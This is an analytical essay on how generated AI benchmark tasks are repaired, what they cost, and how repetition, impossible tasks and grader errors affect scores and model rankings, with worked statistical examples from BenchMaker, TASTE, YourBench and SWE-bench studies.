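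Wang and colleagues attribute this to builders' preference for work that is easy to describe and check. Another likely reason is that builders, many of whom are programmers, write tasks about work they know. The study does not separate these explanations. Employment is also an imperfect measure of what people ask agents to do. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, a benchmark with many coding tasks may match current use well, even though it is a poor sample of work in general.

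In this comparison, generated sets did not always cover fewer kinds of work than sets made by people. ColBench, which Wang and colleagues class as automatically generated, covers 10 of the 23 broad job families, compared with 7 for TheAgentCompany and 11 for GDPval, both of which people made. However, ColBench's individual tasks are simpler, tend to involve fewer fields and skills than those in the other two sets, and are closer to parts of a job than to whole assignments.

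Taking tasks directly from logs does not by itself settle all three parts of realism, because builders still have to choose which requests to keep. *K-Bench* (2026), which consists of scientists' requests to agents, describes the options. WildBench selected 1,024 challenging tasks from over a million chat logs, so easy requests are missing. RealClawBench has 281 tasks from developers' sessions with agents and aims to preserve the original proportions of requests. However, each task needed reconstructed files and software and a program to grade it, so the benchmark includes only requests for which this was possible. *K-Bench* uses neither reconstructed files and software nor grading programs, which leaves the mix of requests intact but makes every score depend on the opinion of judges.

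## Can generated tasks be repaired?

Builders can repair most of the faults in generated tasks, but no repair so far removes all of them. In three projects from 2025 and 2026, reviewers read samples of questions that had been through automatic checks or came from carefully chosen source texts, and still found faults in about 7% to 15% of them. Some repairs also cause new problems, usually by making tasks easier or less natural.

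### Having the generator check its own answers

When Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini directly, many of the maths tasks it generated had wrong answers. They then built a more elaborate generator, BenchMaker, around the same model, adding one repair at a time and measuring the result after each.

The first repair, choosing the candidate with the most unusual wording, deals with repetition. The next two deal with wrong answers. In the second, the model checks each part of a task while writing it and starts again if it finds a mistake. In the third, it solves the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the reference answer, it compares the two worked solutions and chooses which to keep, but the question stays in the set.

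The last two repairs make the tasks harder. BenchMaker measures a task's difficulty by how often the model's attempts differ from the reference answer. It prompts the model to write a harder task, using the hardest ones so far as examples. In the full version, the prompt also includes strategies for increasing difficulty, such as requiring more steps of reasoning.

| Version | Correctness of answers | Error rate on hardest tasks | Correlation with scores on MATH |
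|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| + varied wording | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| + checking each part | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| + comparing with its own attempts | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| + hard tasks as examples | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| + strategies for difficulty (full version) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The correctness column gives scores from o3-mini, on a scale where the human-made benchmark MATH gets 1. The other two columns come from testing 21 models.

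The two checks raised correctness from 0.66 to 0.99, while models' error rate on the hardest tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models had failed some of these tasks only because the reference answers were wrong. If this explains the drop, wrong reference answers caused about a fifth of the original failures. But the first check may also have made the tasks easier, because a model that starts again after every mistake tends to end up with questions it can handle.

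Making BenchMaker's tasks harder lowered their correctness to 0.92, so some of the added difficulty may come from errors. BenchMaker's measure of difficulty doesn't distinguish hard tasks from incorrect ones, because the model's attempts also differ from the reference answer when that answer is wrong.

The check that did most for correctness barely changed the correlation with MATH, which rose from 0.78 to 0.79. Varied wording did far more for the correlation, although it slightly lowered correctness. An argument in the paper's appendix helps to explain this. Suppose a fraction K of the tasks have corrupted answers, a model's true accuracy on the others is θ, and its chance of matching a corrupted answer is p. Its expected score is

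π = (1 − K)θ + Kp.

If p is the same for every model, the errors shrink the gaps between scores but leave the order unchanged. They can still make a ranking less statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues conclude otherwise because K cancels out of the formula for the test, but the observed scores in the formula still depend on K. On 1,000 sound tasks, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% differ by 2.7 standard errors. If 30% of the answers are wrong and each model matches a tenth of those, the scores become 59% and 55.5%, which differ by only 1.6 standard errors.

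The models may also differ in p, the share of the generator's wrong answers that they match. If the weaker model tends to make the same mistakes as the generator and matches 30% of its wrong answers, it scores 61.5%, which is higher than the stronger model's score.

The full version of BenchMaker also correlated strongly with the other two human-made benchmarks, at 0.97 for MMLU-Pro and 0.95 for HellaSwag. However, the 21 models range from Phi-2, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3. A high correlation across that range shows that a set can separate weak models from strong ones, but not that it can rank models of similar ability.

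Yuan and colleagues also read 80 of BenchMaker's tasks themselves. Three had wrong answers and three had confusing questions, an error rate of 7.5%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 15%. The automatic judge flagged five of the 80, but only three of those were among the six. The correctness scores in the table are therefore approximate. Some errors can also pass every check, because the same model writes the tasks, solves them and compares the answers, and it may make the same mistake each time.

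Several simpler repairs did not work well. Having the model review a finished task as a whole helped slightly in mathematics and hardly at all in language understanding. When the model rated the difficulty of its own language-understanding tasks, its ratings correlated only 0.09 with their real difficulty, compared with 0.42 when it had to solve them. Adding more answer options soon stopped making questions harder, perhaps because the model ran out of convincing wrong answers. Claude had a similar weakness in the dental examination.

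These repairs are cheap, at half a cent per task compared with a fifth of a cent for direct prompting. Using the larger GPT-4o as the generator cost about 16 times as much and gave almost the same results.

### Writing the task around its solution

CreativeDC reduces repetition by having a model collect ideas before it writes. *A Matter of TASTE* instead controls variety through the solutions, using a method called TASTE. The method first chooses the order in which an agent should use the tools, then has a model write a customer-service task that requires that order. The researchers measure coverage by these sequences, ignoring names and wording.

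Most random sequences make no sense. When TASTE's sampler picked airline tools at random, a judging model found only 6.7% of the sequences plausible. The sampler therefore learns from the judge's verdicts. It keeps two sets of counts, one from plausible sequences and one from implausible ones, of how often each tool follows the previous two. Apart from an exponent that declines during training, the probability of choosing tool t next is

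P(t) ∝ S⁺(t) / S⁻(t),

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the tool's smoothed frequencies in the two sets. Changing a reservation just after cancelling it, for example, soon becomes unlikely. After 3,000 rounds, the judge found 86.7% of the sequences plausible.

TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and takes a central example from each group. Gemini-3-Flash writes a scenario for each example and fills in the database, and a program confirms that the reference calls run. An agent then tests the user's instructions by attempting the task in conversation with a simulated user. As a hint, it receives the correct calls in shuffled order, with at least 30% of the details in each call blanked out. The hint is partial because the agent could copy the solution from a complete list, but with no hint it might fail a sound task because the task is hard.

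Finally, Gemini-3-Pro makes the task harder without changing the solution. It may make the user vague, insistent or mistaken, and may add decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. The harder task then goes through the check with hints again.

The researchers compared TASTE's tasks with a corrected version of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. The 50 airline tasks in that version use 30 different tool sequences, while TASTE's 50 each use a different one. The number of distinct runs of three tools rose from 24 to 333 for the airline, from 92 to 418 for a shop and from 86 to 365 for a phone company. Part of this increase comes from longer solutions, which average 11 calls instead of 3 for the airline. But the share of runs that are distinct, averaged over runs of two to six tools, also rose from 37–39% to 65–78%.

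Current models still produce repeated tool sequences when prompted for them directly. GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, produced 56 distinct airline sequences out of 100, compared with 68 out of 100 from TASTE's sampler at the same lengths. The researchers did not check either set for plausibility in this comparison.

The wider coverage can make requests less realistic. In one of TASTE's shop tasks, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because they "accidentally closed the previous one". The sequence required a third call, so the model had to invent a reason for it.

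### Are the new tasks hard or faulty?

Models score much lower on TASTE's tasks. The paper reports that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. However, the 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that it passed three times out of three, whereas the other figures are for single attempts. For single attempts, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer, the scores were:

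| Setting | Original tasks | TASTE's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Shop | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Phone company | 0.94 | 0.61 |

When Gemini-3-Flash was tested with itself as the simulated customer, its scores fell from 0.72–0.90 to 0.34–0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores fell by only 8 to 13 points with the same simulated customer.

Impossible tasks can explain little of this. No agent passed 15 of the 278 new tasks, but the researchers checked all 15 by hand and found them valid. Even if all 15 had been faulty, they would have lowered the overall score by only about five points. At least one agent passed each of the other 263 tasks, so these are possible. Some may still be ambiguous enough that a careful agent often reaches a final state the grader rejects.

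The researchers tested the check with hints on 136 older tasks, 17 of which were invalid. They report that 97% to 100% of the tasks it accepted were valid, and conclude that any task that passes is almost certainly valid. But that percentage depends on how many of the candidates are invalid. Judging by the published figures, the check accepted about two of the 17 invalid tasks and about 80% of the valid ones. If half of TASTE's candidates were invalid, about 13% of the accepted tasks would be too. If all of those were impossible, a score of 0.94 would fall only to about 0.82.

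A smaller experiment suggests that most of the fall comes from the hardening step. The researchers adapted TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Four agents passed 84% to 86% of the 50 new tasks before hardening, and 50% to 60% afterwards. The tasks were hardened against only two of these agents, but the other two agents' scores fell by similar amounts. Since agents passed up to 86% of the unhardened tasks, at most about one in seven can have been impossible, so writing tasks around solutions did not itself produce many broken ones.

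Hardening could still introduce faults, especially when a simulated customer has to be difficult but eventually cooperate. Gemini-3-Flash passed 34% of the hardened airline tasks when one model played the customer and 56% when another did, compared with 72% and 82% of the original tasks. Some of the difference between the two customer models may be chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but part of it may come from how each model plays the customer.

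Faulty tasks therefore probably account for only a small part of the fall. The paper concludes that high scores on the older benchmark often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. The results support the narrower conclusion that agents who serve cooperative customers well do much worse with long requests from customers who mislead them.

### Computed answers and tools made to order

Another way to avoid wrong reference answers is to calculate the answers. For *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT proposed question templates based on collections of data such as flight records, restaurant reviews and a synthetic diary. People selected templates for questions that a model could answer only by looking up the data. A program then filled in values from the data, producing questions such as whether the flight from Los Angeles to Chicago Midway on a certain day was cancelled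 or diverted.

A second program found each answer by running operations that correspond to the agent's own tools. This avoids one of WorkBench's faults, where a function could read records that the agent's tools could not reach. Because the values come from the data, no question can include a flight or restaurant that the generator made up.

The repair does not reduce repetition. Zhuang and colleagues made 1,430 of ToolQA's 1,530 questions from 117 templates, an average of about 12 per template. All 100 easy questions about scientific papers came from one template.

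*ToolHop* makes tools to fit 995 questions with known answers. The questions come from an existing dataset that breaks each one into steps. One question is which day of the week the English inventor behind the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born on. The steps are to find the inventor (Herbert Akroyd Stuart), his date of birth (28 January 1864) and the day (Thursday). For each step, GPT-4o describes a tool, adds options to make it more versatile, and writes code that has to return the known answer. The set has 3,912 tools, three to seven for each question.

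This prevents requests that need a missing function and ensures that the steps depend on one another. But the tools may be far narrower than their descriptions suggest. In the paper's example, the function for looking up inventors has Herbert Akroyd Stuart's name written into its code. A tool like that can test whether an agent makes the right calls in the right order, but not whether it can search a large database with many similar entries.

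Some questions can also be answered without the tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36% correctly without them and 38% when it had to use them. GPT-4o benefited more clearly, improving from 23% to 49%, the best result among the 14 models tested.

### Questions from a document

A model that relies on its own knowledge to write questions cannot reliably write ones that go beyond that knowledge. Giving it a document helps because writing a question with the text in view is easier than answering it without the text. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) uses this difference in difficulty to generate tests for any subject that has suitable texts.

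Their program splits a document into sections. A model lists the topics in each section that would make good, difficult questions, then writes one question per topic, with an answer and a justification. The models under test see only the question. Taking the sections and topics in turn also spreads the questions across the document, which helps counter generators' tendency to focus on the most conspicuous passage.

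To validate the method, Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. They generated new questions from the same passages and compared how the two versions ranked the models. The human-written questions were not entirely original, because a model had rewritten most of them to make sense without the passage and had added wrong answer options. These are some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

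| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Majurski and Matuszek conclude that their findings hold for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but for most generators the agreement is much weaker with open-ended ones. The choice of generator also matters a great deal, only partly because small models write worse questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%.

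The likely reason is that some generators write long questions with so much information that they help the model find the answer. The prompt requires each question to include everything a reader needs to understand it without the document, which prevents missing details. Generators that wrote longer questions tended to produce easier tests, although the trend is rough.

In a more demanding test, Majurski and Matuszek had the open model gpt-oss-120b recreate six MMLU-Pro subjects from textbooks. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83. They then read 120 of the questions and found 111 completely accurate and 104 fully supported by the textbook. In many of the unsupported questions, the model had added correct information that was not in the textbook.

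The textbook was the standard even where it was less precise than the generator. One answer failed because it called the protective layer on stainless steel chromium oxide, while the textbook's wording was only "an oxide layer". Chromium oxide is correct, so a few of the nine answers judged inaccurate may differ from the textbook without being wrong.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025), another document-based generator, adds checks for invented content and repetition. Several models write questions about each section of a document, and each answer has to quote the passages that support it. A program discards questions whose quotations do not closely match the source. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the answer.

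To reduce repetition, the program groups questions with very similar embeddings and keeps one from each group. It weights that question by the size of its group, so a point covered by ten generated questions still counts ten times as much as a point covered by one. Shashidhar and colleagues chose this weighting because they consider frequently covered points more important, but those points may only be more conspicuous.

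Twenty annotators reviewed about 2,000 of the questions, with three ratings per question, and judged about 85% valid on average. The questions from o3-mini were 96% valid but not very varied. Qwen2.5 32B produced the most varied questions, but somewhat fewer of them were valid. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both validity and variety, so a generator can combine the two.

Shashidhar and colleagues also recreated seven subjects from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from a few Wikipedia pages each. When they averaged each model's scores over all the subjects, the models ranked in the same order as on the original. But for individual subjects, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.38. This is a serious weakness because the main reason to generate questions from documents is to test models on a narrow subject that has no benchmark yet.

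The models also scored lower on the new questions than on the original ones. Shashidhar and colleagues present the drop as an advantage, but unanswerable questions would also lower scores. Majurski and Matuszek say their own method is not yet suitable for testing the strongest models.

### Three annotators and 4,427 tasks

People can also read every generated task and reject the bad ones. In *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), this removed almost two thirds of the tasks.

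Their generator had built-in safeguards. It linked 33 tools for images, sound and text wherever the output of one could serve as the input of another, then sampled chains of up to three tools. It attached a real input, such as a photograph, to each chain, and GPT-4 wrote a matching request. A program then turned the chain into the reference solution, which made invented tool calls unlikely. Even so, three computer science students rated every task, and all three approved only 1,565 of the 4,427 (35%).

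The other 65% were not all faulty, because one rejection was enough to exclude a task. If each annotator independently approved 90% of the sound tasks, all three would approve only 73% of them, and the 1,565 approved tasks would imply that about half of the original set was sound. In the other half, the planned chain of tools would not properly fulfil the request, which can happen even when the chain is technically valid.

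Checking the tasks this way took about 13,300 judgements by annotators, or between eight and nine for every task they approved. They judged only whether the solution fulfilled the request, so an approved request could still reveal which tools it needed, as the request for a children's book illustration did. Ma and colleagues later reduced the set to 882 tasks because some tools appeared far too often.

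### The tasks a solver leaves behind

ToolBench and *Endless Terminals* keep only the tasks that a model can complete. Such filters need little human work, but they also discard sound tasks that are too hard for the model.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are impossible, 400 are easy and 400 are hard. The solver completes 95% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. A filter that keeps only the tasks solved in one attempt removes all the impossible tasks and leaves 380 easy and 80 hard ones. The share of hard tasks falls from half of the valid tasks to 17% of the filtered set.

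The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a rival model completes 90% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. On all 800 valid tasks, the rival would score 75% and the solver 57.5%. On the filtered set, the rival would score about 85% and the solver about 82%. Filtering removes the broken tasks, but it also shrinks the rival's lead from 17.5 percentage points to about 3.

Allowing more attempts reduces the bias. With 16 attempts, as in *Endless Terminals*, a task that the solver completes 20% of the time has a 97% chance of staying in the set. But a task that it completes 1% of the time has only a 15% chance, and a task that it can't complete has no chance. Terminal-Bench 3 showed that such tasks can be common.

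When the model's attempts disagree with the reference answer, BenchMaker keeps the question and reconsiders the answer, which avoids some of the bias. *A Matter of TASTE* gives its solver hints, but the solver still rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid shop tasks in the test on older tasks. As another safeguard, TASTE checks an easy version of each task before making it harder. But the harder version has to pass the same check, and if it keeps failing, the program replaces it with a milder version or the original easy one. The solver's ability with hints therefore still limits how hard the set can become.

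## How should a larger set be weighed against repetition and errors?

Adding tasks makes a score depend less on which tasks happen to be in the set. Near-duplicates weaken this benefit because they add little information, and adding more tasks does not correct a fault that lowers every score or favours one model. A large generated set can therefore rank models well even if many of its tasks are impossible. For estimating a model's success rate, a small, carefully checked set is often better.

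### Cents and hours

Generating a task costs cents, while writing one by hand takes hours of paid work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, compared the two costs for nearly the same occupations. They used GPT-5-mini to write requests and GPT-5.2 to check them, and produced 50 requests for each of 43 occupations for under $1,000, or less than 50 cents each. GDPval has 30 tasks from professionals for each of 44 occupations, and Wan and colleagues estimate that these cost at least $566,000, or about $430 each.

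They have only low to medium confidence in that estimate. It multiplies five expert reviews per task by 109 minutes and the average wage, and leaves out the time spent writing the tasks. GDPval's creators did not report how long experts took to review a task, so the estimate uses the time they took to review a model's answer. The generated requests have no reference solutions, so a judge model compares each response with one from o3-mini. Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's tasks better, partly because they ask for finished work such as a legal brief.

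Other projects report their costs in money or working time. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), one of the cheaper recent projects, made 1,854 tasks from five books for $515.

| Source | Year | Kind of task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | Generated dialogue | $0.10 |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 2025 | Generated questions on one subject | Under $2 and 5 minutes for the whole set |
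| Yuan and colleagues | 2026 | Generated question (GPT-4o mini) | $0.005 and 0.4 minutes |
| *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* | 2026 | Generated question | $0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | Human-written dialogue | $8 |
| Mialon and colleagues | 2023 | Human-written question | 2 hours, including two solvers and repairs |
| Xu and colleagues | 2024 | Human-written office task | About 17 hours |

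These figures do not all cover the same work. The $8 for an API-Bank dialogue excludes the 98 person-days that engineers spent on the tools, or about two and a half hours for each released dialogue. The generated dialogues avoided that work because their tools do not exist. TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks took about 3,000 hours, an average of 17 each. Xu and colleagues say that some of the more complex tasks took over 10 hours each, which suggests that much of the total went into work the tasks share, such as building the simulated company. More tasks in the same company would then take less time each.

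Difficult coding tasks can take even more time. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites over 40 hours of maintainers' time per task for FrontierCode, a human-written benchmark.

### Checking and running cost more than generating

Generated tasks become much more expensive when builders reject most of the candidates. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must reason about what others know, a candidate cost $0.74 but an accepted task cost $9.70, because the pipeline made about 13 attempts for every task it kept. Checking by a second model accounted for about half of the $515 spent on the questions from five books.

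Human checking costs far more. Shashidhar and colleagues collected about 6,000 ratings to check 2,000 questions, a small part of the more than 150,000 they released. Solving a task takes longer than reading a question. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that one person would need three hours for each of its 110 web research tasks, so having every task solved once at $15 an hour would cost $45 per task, or $4,950 in total. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, experts who had not seen the tasks solved 96 of them from scratch in an average of 1.37 hours each. They found a minor problem in 10% of these tasks, although other experts had already written and reviewed them.

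In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, only 45% of candidate tasks passed expert review. If builders paid $45 to have each candidate solved and kept 45% of them, each task in the final set would cost $100. It would then hardly matter whether generating a candidate cost half a cent or 50 cents.

Near-duplicate tasks are cheap to generate, but running agents on them in every evaluation can be expensive. *DRFLOW* (2026) reports that generating one of its research tasks with GPT-5.2 costs $0.40 to $0.70, while one agent's attempt costs $3 to $6. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an attempt costs about $48 on average, and one run of the whole benchmark costs about $30,600 with GPT-6 Astra.

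### What ten versions of a task are worth

Suppose a set has n tasks, grouped into families of m related tasks, such as tasks from the same template. Let σ² be the variance of a model's score on a single task, and let ρ be the correlation between its scores on two tasks from the same family. Assume that scores on tasks from different families are uncorrelated. If ρ is 1, the model passes or fails each family as a whole, and if ρ is 0, scores within a family are uncorrelated too.

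The variance of the average score is the sum of the variances and covariances of all the tasks, divided by n². Each task contributes its own variance, σ², and a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its family. The total is

[nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent tasks would give σ²/n, so the bracket measures the loss from repetition. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision, is

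n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 tasks in 100 families of ten, with ρ = 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the set is equivalent to about 182 independent tasks. For a model that passes 70%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 tasks were independent. WorkBench's 690 tasks from 69 templates would be equivalent to about 125 independent tasks at the same correlation.

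Adding more versions soon helps very little. With 100 families and ρ = 0.5, the effective size cannot exceed 100/0.5 = 200, however many versions each family has. Ten times as many versions would raise it only from 182 to 198, whereas ten times as many families would raise it to 1,818.

Cheap sets tend to come in families because a variation costs less than a new idea. In *A2RBench* (2026), which generates abstract puzzles, a verified seed task costs $0.19 and a variation half a cent. Let F be the extra cost of starting a new family and V the cost of each version in it. The number of versions that gives the most precision for the money is then

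m = √[(F/V) · (1 − ρ)/ρ].

With F = $0.185, V = $0.005 and ρ = 0.5, the best number is about six. But V should also include the cost of running the task. If each attempt costs even $1, the best number is one, and the money is better spent on new seeds.

In practice, families differ in size and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect directly from the scores. They start from the usual squared error and add

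(1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same family, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If the model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, these products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for three existing benchmarks. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and its clustered error was 1.88 times the usual one. Dividing the 2,500 questions by the square of this ratio gives an effective size of about 700, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.28. In DROP, whose 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, giving an effective size of about 1,030. In RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The loss varies so much that builders need to measure it for each set.

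The calculation also requires knowing which tasks are related. Tasks can be grouped by the template, passage or original they came from, but near-duplicates from direct prompting have no such label, so someone has to group them first. If the grouping misses related tasks, the error bars will still be too narrow.

### Impossible tasks distort scores more than rankings

If no model can pass a share u of the tasks, a model that passes a share s of the others scores (1 − u)s on the whole set, and the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − u. *StableToolBench* counted 335 of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks as unsolvable, so u is about 0.30. Models that pass 60% and 70% of the solvable tasks would then score about 42% and 49% overall. ToolBench's original rule passed every attempt at a task judged unsolvable, so the same models would score about 72% and 79% if all those judgements were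 correct. In both cases the gap falls from ten points to about seven.

A larger set from the same generator would only make these wrong scores more precise. Dividing by 1 − u corrects them, but only if u is known accurately. If a reviewer finds 30 impossible tasks in a random sample of 100, u could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, so an observed score of 42% could mean a true score anywhere from 53% to 68%. Finding and removing the faulty tasks gives a much better estimate.

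Expert-written sets also need their errors corrected. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised eight models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items that had a wrong question or answer.

Impossible tasks do less harm to a ranking if the models are compared task by task. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. Both models fail an impossible task, so the difference is zero. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, they multiply the average difference by 1 − u and its standard error by about √(1 − u), so the comparison is about as precise as it would be without them. The 1,100 tasks are therefore about as informative as 765 solvable ones for deciding which model is better.

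Yuan and colleagues' test for sets with wrong reference answers compares the two overall scores instead. It assumes that both models match the wrong answers equally often. Dividing the observed gap by 1 − K, where K is the share of wrong answers, then gives the true gap, but it also enlarges the standard error by the same factor. K therefore cancels, which leaves

z = d√N / √(v_A + v_B),

where d is the observed gap between models A and B on N tasks, and v is π(1 − π) for a model with an observed score of π.

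A value above about 1.64 would occur less than 5% of the time if model A were no better than model B. A researcher can use the formula without knowing how many answers are wrong.

For the models that appear to score 42% and 49% on ToolBench, z is about 3.3, but it would be about 4.1 on the 765 solvable tasks alone. The formula loses precision because it treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. If the models' successes on the solvable tasks are unrelated, Miller's task-by-task comparison gives about 4.1 with or without the impossible tasks. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. If they came in families of ten with ρ = 0.5, z would have to be divided by √5.5, which would lower it from 3.3 to 1.4, too low to be convincing.

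### Random errors and errors that favour a model

Graders make mistakes on sound tasks as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for human checkers that applies equally to automatic graders. If a grader passes a share a of correct attempts and a share b of incorrect ones, a model with a true score of θ appears to score

r = aθ + b(1 − θ).

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, true scores of 60% and 70% appear as 61% and 69.5%. Both are within one point of the true score, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. If such mistakes are random and equally common for all models, about 40% more tasks make up for the lost precision.

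Real grading mistakes are often less random. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on 30 machine-built coding tasks and judged five of the verdicts wrong. In all five, an agent had failed for omitting details, such as the priority of an item, that the task never mentioned. Adding more tasks of this kind would not correct the scores, and could favour a model that had seen the original code in training and so knew the missing details.

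Errors that favour one model are the most serious, because a larger set makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Suppose two models are equally good, but the grader accepts wrong answers from one of them often enough to add two points to its score. Chance would usually hide that difference in a set of 500 tasks, but in a set of 50,000 the difference would look like clear evidence that the favoured model is better.

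Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found errors of about this size in SWE-bench Verified. They applied stricter tests to fixes the benchmark had accepted from its top 30 agents. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes, and the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. This variation was more than chance would explain, with a spread of about 2 points, while the scores of neighbours in the ranking typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

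Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not already tied. However, removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. With 500 tasks, the benchmark can reliably detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten is 1.4 points. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of tasks, detecting a gap that small would take about 20 times as many tasks, or roughly 10,000. Even then, differences in how often the tests accept wrong fixes could determine the order.

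### BenchMaker at four sizes

Yuan and colleagues measured how the size of a generated set affects its agreement with MMLU-Pro. The correlation between 21 models' scores on the two benchmarks was 0.898 with 125 generated tasks per subject, 0.940 with 250, 0.961 with 375 and 0.969 with 500. Each additional 125 tasks raised the correlation by less than the previous 125. Across the 13 subjects, the full sets have between 1,625 and 6,500 tasks and cost between about $8 and $33, at half a cent per task.

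Chance in the choice of tasks probably explains little of this rise. With 1,625 independent tasks, the standard error of a model's score is at most 1.2 points, which would barely affect a correlation across models as different as Phi-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Repetition may contribute, since it makes the effective size smaller than the number of tasks. Difficulty may also contribute. BenchMaker uses its hardest tasks so far as examples, and its tasks become harder as it continues, so the smaller sets are easier if they consist of earlier tasks. Yuan and colleagues did not separate these effects.

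Ranking models of similar ability takes far more precision than separating weak models from strong ones. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models four times out of five takes about 970 independent tasks under reasonable assumptions. If the tasks came in families of ten, and the differences between the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 within a family, the same comparison would take about 5,300 tasks. The correlation for differences may be lower than the correlation for a single model's scores, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out.

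### A hundred expert tasks or a thousand generated ones

The choice between a small expert-written set and a large generated one depends on whether the goal is to estimate a success rate or a ranking. Suppose a model's true score is 70%. An expert-written set has 100 unrelated tasks, 2% of which are impossible. A generated set has 1,000 tasks in families of ten with ρ = 0.5, and either 10% or 3% of the tasks are impossible. The typical error of the score is the square root of the sum of the squared bias from impossible tasks and the squared standard error.

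| Set | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical error of the score (points) | Effective size for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert-written, 2% impossible | 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 98 |
| 1,000 generated, 10% impossible | 7.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 164 |
| 1,000 generated, 3% impossible | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 176 |

The expert-written set is better for estimating the success rate unless fewer than about 5% of the generated tasks are impossible. The generated set is better for ranking two models until nearly half of its tasks are impossible.

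This comparison assumes that the faults affect all models equally and that both sets measure the same ability. The second assumption may fail even when every task is sound. Wan and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models' scores on the generated sets and on GDPval for the same occupations. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each occupation has only 50 generated tasks and 30 from GDPval. More tasks would reduce the noise, but the generated tasks would still be requests to a chatbot, while GDPval tasks require finished work.

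Running every task several times can also provide more information from a small set. In Miller's example of a benchmark with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further attempts could not reduce it below about 6.6, because there would still be only 198 questions.

Another way to tell models apart is to give credit for how good each result is. ALE-Bench has only 40 tasks, all from programming contests, but its official scores separate the ten best models into three groups. When Dong, Zhan and Hu counted only whether each attempt matched the median human contestant, the same ten models were indistinguishable. Partial credit may also explain why *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of coding tasks written by experts, separates seven current models into four groups.

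The usual error bars are unreliable for sets this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against them for sets with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a model passes all 20 tasks in a set, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 86% would also pass all 20 about one time in twenty.

A large set of sound tasks may also contain few that distinguish the models. After the repairs in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), at least one model solves each of the 642 coding tasks, and the leading models solve about 99%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini tie on 591 of the tasks and differ only on the other 51, of which Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30.
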